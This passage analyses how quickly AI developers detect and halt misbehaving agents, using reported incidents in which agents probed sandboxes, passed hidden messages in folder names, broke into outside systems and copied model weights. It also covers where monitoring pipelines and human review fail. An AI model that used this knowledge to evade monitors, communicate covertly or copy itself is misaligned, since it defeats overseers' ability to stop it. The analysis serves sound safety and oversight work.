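Under the August rule, the system wakes three teams, which share the duty to pause a run. This makes it more likely that someone responds, but each team may also assume that another is handling the problem. The announcement doesn't settle whether one team can pause a run over another's objection. The research team has a stake in the run continuing, and OpenAI's executives had earlier responded to a warning about poor monitoring by insisting that tests proceed as fast as possible.

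A night shift therefore needs the authority to stop an expensive run without a manager's approval. With Control Room, the person on duty doesn't have to understand a researcher's code or find out who wrote it before stopping a run. The September case suggests that having someone awake is not enough, because a person was looking at the alert within minutes and the agent still ran for hours.

An automatic halt would remove that delay. If OpenAI had stopped the September run as soon as the monitor flagged it, the response would have taken less than 16 minutes. In the 29-minute illustration, this would reduce the chance of being too late from over 99% to about 42%. An automatic rule also works as well at weekends as on weekdays, and nobody has to weigh a possible false alarm against a colleague's deadline. OpenAI concluded after July that it needed safeguards "that operate at the speed of the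 AI agents themselves".

The main argument against automatic halts is the risk of false alarms, which can do more than waste time. An agent halted while updating a live system may leave the update half finished, and users may then face a failure the agent was about to prevent. Staff who see too many needless halts may also press for a less sensitive trigger.

Automatic responses are easiest to justify when an alarm has few innocent explanations. OpenAI's November trigger is a good choice because a model in an environment without internet access has no legitimate reason to reach the internet. Attack code is a poor trigger in a hacking test, where the agent is supposed to write it. For ambiguous alarms like this, a short automatic pause is better than a halt.

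OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Requiring evidence before a restart seems right after a serious violation, but if every pause led to days of paperwork, the engineer on duty would hesitate to pause a run. An hour-long pause should be easy to lift, and the heavier requirements should apply only when the alarm turns out to be real.

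### Published times

OpenAI presents the 35 seconds as a time Control Room achieves, so the table marks it as stated performance rather than a target or an observed halt. None of the other times is a test result.

| Developer | What the time covers | Time | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since August 2026 | Activity surfaces to alert | 30 min | Target |
| OpenAI, since August 2026 | Most serious alerts to pause, unless staff rule out a violation | 30 min | Target |
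| OpenAI, November 2026 | Decision to halt a research job to end of model output | 35 s | Stated performance |
| OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | Alert to first runs stopped | 5 h 34 min | Observed |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Misbehaviour to flag | Within 15 min | Observed |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Flag to start of human review | 3 min | Observed |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Start of human review to halt | 2.5 h | Observed |
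| Anthropic, January 2026 incident | Break-in to discovery | About 7 months | Observed |
| Anthropic | Alert, review and halt | No published target found | – |
| Google DeepMind | Alert, review and halt | No published time found | – |
| Meta | Alert, review and halt | No published time found | – |

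## How can detection and response times be tested before an incident?

The deadline calculations above used 29 minutes, a figure for human criminals. A developer could instead measure how long its own agents take to reach each entrenchment step in a test network, and how long the organisation takes to halt an agent after its first misbehaving action. Researchers seldom measure the two together, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that there is no common measure of the pace of attack and defence.

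Both measurements need many trials, because typical times can be misleading. Suppose five test agents create a spare administrator account after 5, 20, 40, 60 and 120 minutes, and five drills end in a halt after 10, 15, 30, 50 and 300 minutes. The median halt takes 30 minutes and the median agent takes 40, but if we pair every agent with every drill, the agent creates its account before the halt in 12 of the 25 pairs.

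### Agents in simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network with weaknesses planted in it. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

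AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. By the summer, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps and finished in six or seven of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. A later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

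These results show how far agents get but not how quickly, because AISI plots steps against tokens rather than minutes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports success rates without times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scored almost the same on evading defences (52% and 51%). If this pattern holds elsewhere, newer agents leave overseers less time without being much harder to detect.

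Some smaller tests do report times. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, Dos Santos (2026) ran agents on a practice network of five machines, starting from an ordinary user's password. The network had three domains (groups of accounts and machines that share administrators). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 took control of all three in a median of 134 minutes over three runs. Dos Santos was testing his own tool on a deliberately weak network, so the time is a rough guide at best. The tool also looked for ways to keep access but, for safety, never installed any, so the 134 minutes don't include the step an overseer most needs to time.

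Most ranges have no defenders, and agents aren't penalised for setting off alarms. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders that watched the network and responded during the attack. In a simulated company, the attacker advanced about three times more slowly and gained control of 45% fewer machines. Attack times measured in an undefended range therefore probably underestimate how long an attack would take on a well-defended network. They are still a sensible starting point for a deadline, since a developer can't assume that its defences will work.

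A developer could adapt such a range cheaply by copying the layout of its own research network and recording when an agent first obtains a credential, creates an account, reaches the backups or sends data out. It would have to repeat the test for each new model because models are improving quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of the security tasks leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next two models it tested exceeded that trend.

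### Why the token budget matters

Evaluators usually limit the tokens, steps or time an agent can use in a test. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), for example, allows 150 steps for breaking into a website, 500 for moving through the network behind it, and two hours for each task, so an agent that would have succeeded in the third hour counts as a failure.

Such limits can distort the results badly. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, a leading model can complete tasks that take a human up to about 2 hours, succeeding four times out of five. With 50 million tokens, that estimate rises to 14 hours. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, agents solved about 8% of tasks only after the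 budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

When evaluators use test runs to set a detection deadline, a run that hits its time limit shows only that the agent needed more time. Evaluators who drop such runs, or count them as proof that the agent can't do the task, will get the distribution of completion times wrong. They should report how the success rate rises with the time limit.

A small budget may also hide an agent's willingness to misbehave, because the test might end before the agent tries. OpenAI found that the longer its July agents could work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board.

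How long an attack takes depends on the speed of token generation as well as the number of tokens. For example, 30 million tokens would take more than eight hours at a hypothetical 1,000 tokens a second, but 50 minutes at 10,000 a second. Faster chips or several agents working in parallel would shorten the attack even with the same model. Evaluators therefore need to record clock time as well as token counts, on hardware like the developer's.

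Cost is a weak reason to test agents with small token budgets. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and about $85 for a 100-million-token run on its range with Claude Opus 4.6. A hundred of the longer runs would cost less than $10,000.

### Timing an agent that copies itself

Copying itself to an outside machine is about the most lasting step an agent can take. AISI's RepliBench, published in spring 2025, broke this down into obtaining computing power, getting model weights out, setting up a copy and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups. But RepliBench scores each task separately, so it can't measure how long the whole process takes.

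In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested whether agents could break into a server through a flawed web application, steal a password, copy a model's weights across and get the copy running. In one trial, they gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough to run on one data-centre chip. It broke into a second machine and copied itself there. That copy did the same to a third machine, and the next copy to a fourth. The machines were on three continents. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened.

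That is the time of a successful chain, and most attempts failed. Air and colleagues recorded how far each attempt got, leaving out those in which the model refused the task:

| Model | Full control of the server | Weights copied | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
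| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |

The Claude models copied the weights of a Qwen model because they have no access to their own. Opus 4.5 got the weights onto the other machine in 86% of attempts, though it looks fairly harmless in the last column. If those weights had been secret, they would have leaked whether or not the copy ever ran, so a developer should set its deadline by the third column.

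The servers were easy targets, with one flaw each and no firewall or intrusion detection. They also had suitable chips, and the agents knew where to find the servers. In practice, finding such a machine might take longer than all the other steps combined. Any limit on the rate of outgoing data also sets a minimum copying time. The larger Qwen model's weights are about 119 gigabytes, which take 20 minutes to send at 100 megabytes a second and more than three hours at 10.

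### Drills, replays and real alerts

There are three main ways to time the defenders.

| Method | What it times | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced drill with a planted incident | The whole response, from first action to halt | Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant |
| Replay of old logs through a new monitor | The time until the monitor raises an alarm | Human judgement, the halt, and how agents would react |
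| Timing of real alerts | The whole response to real misbehaviour | Incidents that nobody noticed |

A drill is the most complete test. The organisers might have an agent on an ordinary coding job create an administrator account at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, on a server where the account can do no damage. Only two or three people would know about the drill in advance. The organisers would record when the agent acts, when a monitor flags it, when somebody opens the alert, when that person decides what to do, and when the agent can no longer act. They could also check whether responders find the account afterwards.

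Some of these drills should take place during hacking tests, because a drill in a quiet office network would not have exposed the weakness behind OpenAI's mistake of 27 June, when staff let a flagged hacking test continue. Drills can also lead staff to mistake a real incident for an exercise. The usual remedy is a rule that everyone treats an alarm as real until the organisers call it off.

OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no program has a legitimate reason to touch, and automated probes that test whether its controls work. Probes can run every hour, so they can quickly reveal a monitor that has stopped working, but they don't show whether a tired engineer will stop an expensive run. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation when nobody responds to an alert. It could test this system by telling the people on duty to ignore an alert.

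One trial by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues shows why a drill has to continue until the attacker is halted. A small model defending the simulated company detected the attacker ten times faster than a much larger one, so a test that measured only detection time would have ranked it first. But the small model never replaced the stolen credentials, and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

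A developer can test part of its response without staging an incident, by timing how long staff take to judge each false alarm. Serious alerts are rare, but false alarms are common enough to provide thousands of measurements of this judgement stage, including at night, before anything has gone wrong.

### OpenAI's replay of July

OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The first leak came at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have gone out by 04:38 on 10 July, about five hours before an agent found the Hugging Face users' credentials.

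A day would have been more than enough time to respond, and even a response as slow as that of 19 July would have ended the attack in time. But the claim doesn't rule out earlier harm. By that hour on 10 July, the agents had been on the internet for more than two days and had broken into the sandbox at Modal. OpenAI doesn't say whether the page would have come before either event.

Any replay of this kind overstates how well the monitor works, because of hindsight. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done. A monitor designed with those events in mind should recognise them, but the next group of agents may behave differently.

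The claim also lacks a false-alarm count. To judge the replay, readers would need to know how many other alarms the monitor would have raised that week, because a useless monitor that flagged every session would also have caught the July agents at once.

A replay of the logs also can't show whether staff, once paged, would have followed the new rule to pause when in doubt. If they had again let the run continue, the page would not have helped. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), which tested models that read security logs, notes that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the response time. A replay therefore tends to measure the part of the response that is already fast. The slowest model in the paper needed less than two minutes to analyse five minutes of logs.

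OpenAI ran a similar test of Auto-Review, its blocking check for coding agents. In preliminary experiments, Auto-Review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This result is a little more informative, because a blocking check doesn't depend on a human responding in time. But OpenAI chose runs it knew were involved in the incident, so the test doesn't show how often Auto-Review would have interrupted legitimate work.

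A fairer replay would fix the monitor's settings before choosing the incident, preferably one from another company that the monitor's designers had never seen. It would also include logs from several ordinary weeks. The developer could slip the resulting alert into the normal queue and see what the person on duty does with it, making the second half of the replay a drill. Anthropic's replay of the malicious package published by Claude Mythos 5 is more persuasive than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic reported that its new after-the-fact monitors missed it.

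### What tests with invented attacks leave out

Developers also test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. An early 2026 study from a research fellowship examined what companies had published about such tests for the agents they use internally. It covered monitoring done after an agent has acted, in which people review what an AI monitor flags. Only OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have published anything, and the study concluded that outsiders could not tell from the published information how well either company's system works.

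Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged the synthetic attacks, but not how many of the attacks reached a person. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If employees notice only the obvious cases, this result doesn't show how well the monitor catches less obvious ones.

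The missing figures matter because losses at each stage multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company monitors 95% of its agents' work, its monitor flags 90% of the attacks in that work, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of the attacks that reach them. None of these rates looks alarming alone, but together they mean that only about 48% of attacks lead to any response.

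The study recommends publishing each of these shares and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also recommends that companies make their synthetic attacks resemble real ones. The July incident shows how hard that is, because few people would have thought to write a transcript in which agents pass messages in folder names.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, one of them is bad, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing each for 30 minutes would take 500 hours, enough to occupy 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Even if the monitor catches the bad session, only about one alarm in a thousand is real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would almost always be right.

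Lowering the monitor's threshold, the level of suspicion at which it raises an alarm, makes it react sooner but adds false alarms. In the next example, 25 reviewers are on duty around the clock and can clear 1,200 alarms a day. The detection times are invented.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Time to detect | Wait for a reviewer after one day | Time to judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
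| 0.05% | 500 | 40 min | Almost none | 30 min | About 70 min |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 min | Almost none | 30 min | About 50 min |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 10 min | 16 h | 30 min | 16 h 40 min |

Going from the first row to the second cuts detection time by twenty minutes. Going from the second to the third cuts it by ten more, but reviewers then fall behind by 800 alarms a day. After a week, a new alarm would wait more than four and a half days for review. The third setting would still score best in a replay because it raises the alarm soonest.

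Reviewers can read the most serious alarms first, which helps if the monitor ranks them correctly. They can also spend three minutes on each alarm instead of thirty, but they will then make more mistakes like that of 27 June. The developer can also add an automatic second check. If it removes 99% of the false alarms, ten a day remain, which take five hours to review. But if it also removes a tenth of the real alarms, no person will ever see those bad sessions. Developers should therefore test the whole chain at the threshold they actually use, with its normal load of false alarms.

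### What developers should publish

A single average or target is weak evidence of whether a company would stop an agent in time. Suppose a company plants 20 test incidents. It halts 12 within ten minutes, four more within an hour and one after nine hours, and it never notices the other three. It could truthfully announce that it halted 94% of detected incidents within an hour, although it halted only 80% of all incidents in that time. Publishing the full distribution of response times, with undetected incidents as a separate group, would show both the nine-hour delay and the three missed incidents.

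The company also has to say when it starts timing. The halt at AISI in July came less than an hour after the alert but days after the first misbehaviour. Both times are worth publishing, because the time from the alert shows how well staff respond, but only the time from the first misbehaviour can be compared with a detection deadline. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen.

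Results for nights and weekends belong in a separate row. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in which agents can run, and the four OpenAI alerts described earlier all came at weekends. About three-quarters of drills should therefore fall outside office hours, which organisers can achieve by choosing the times at random.

Passing a few drills is weak evidence of a low failure rate. A company with a true failure rate of 5% would still have a 60% chance of passing ten drills in a row. To be 95% confident that its rate is below 5%, a company would need to pass 59 in a row, which takes more than a year at one drill a week. Until then, it should publish the number of drills alongside the percentage passed.

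When a developer reports tests of its agents, it should state the token, step and time limits, the hardware, whether anyone defended the network, and how many runs hit a limit. It should also state what share of its agents' work it monitors, because response times apply only to monitored work.

Publishing such figures could help attackers, or a future agent that reads them, choose the hour when oversight is slowest. That is a reason to withhold details of particular monitors and staff rotas, and perhaps to give the night-time figures only in broad ranges. A developer could show the exact times to outside assessors, who could run some of the drills themselves.
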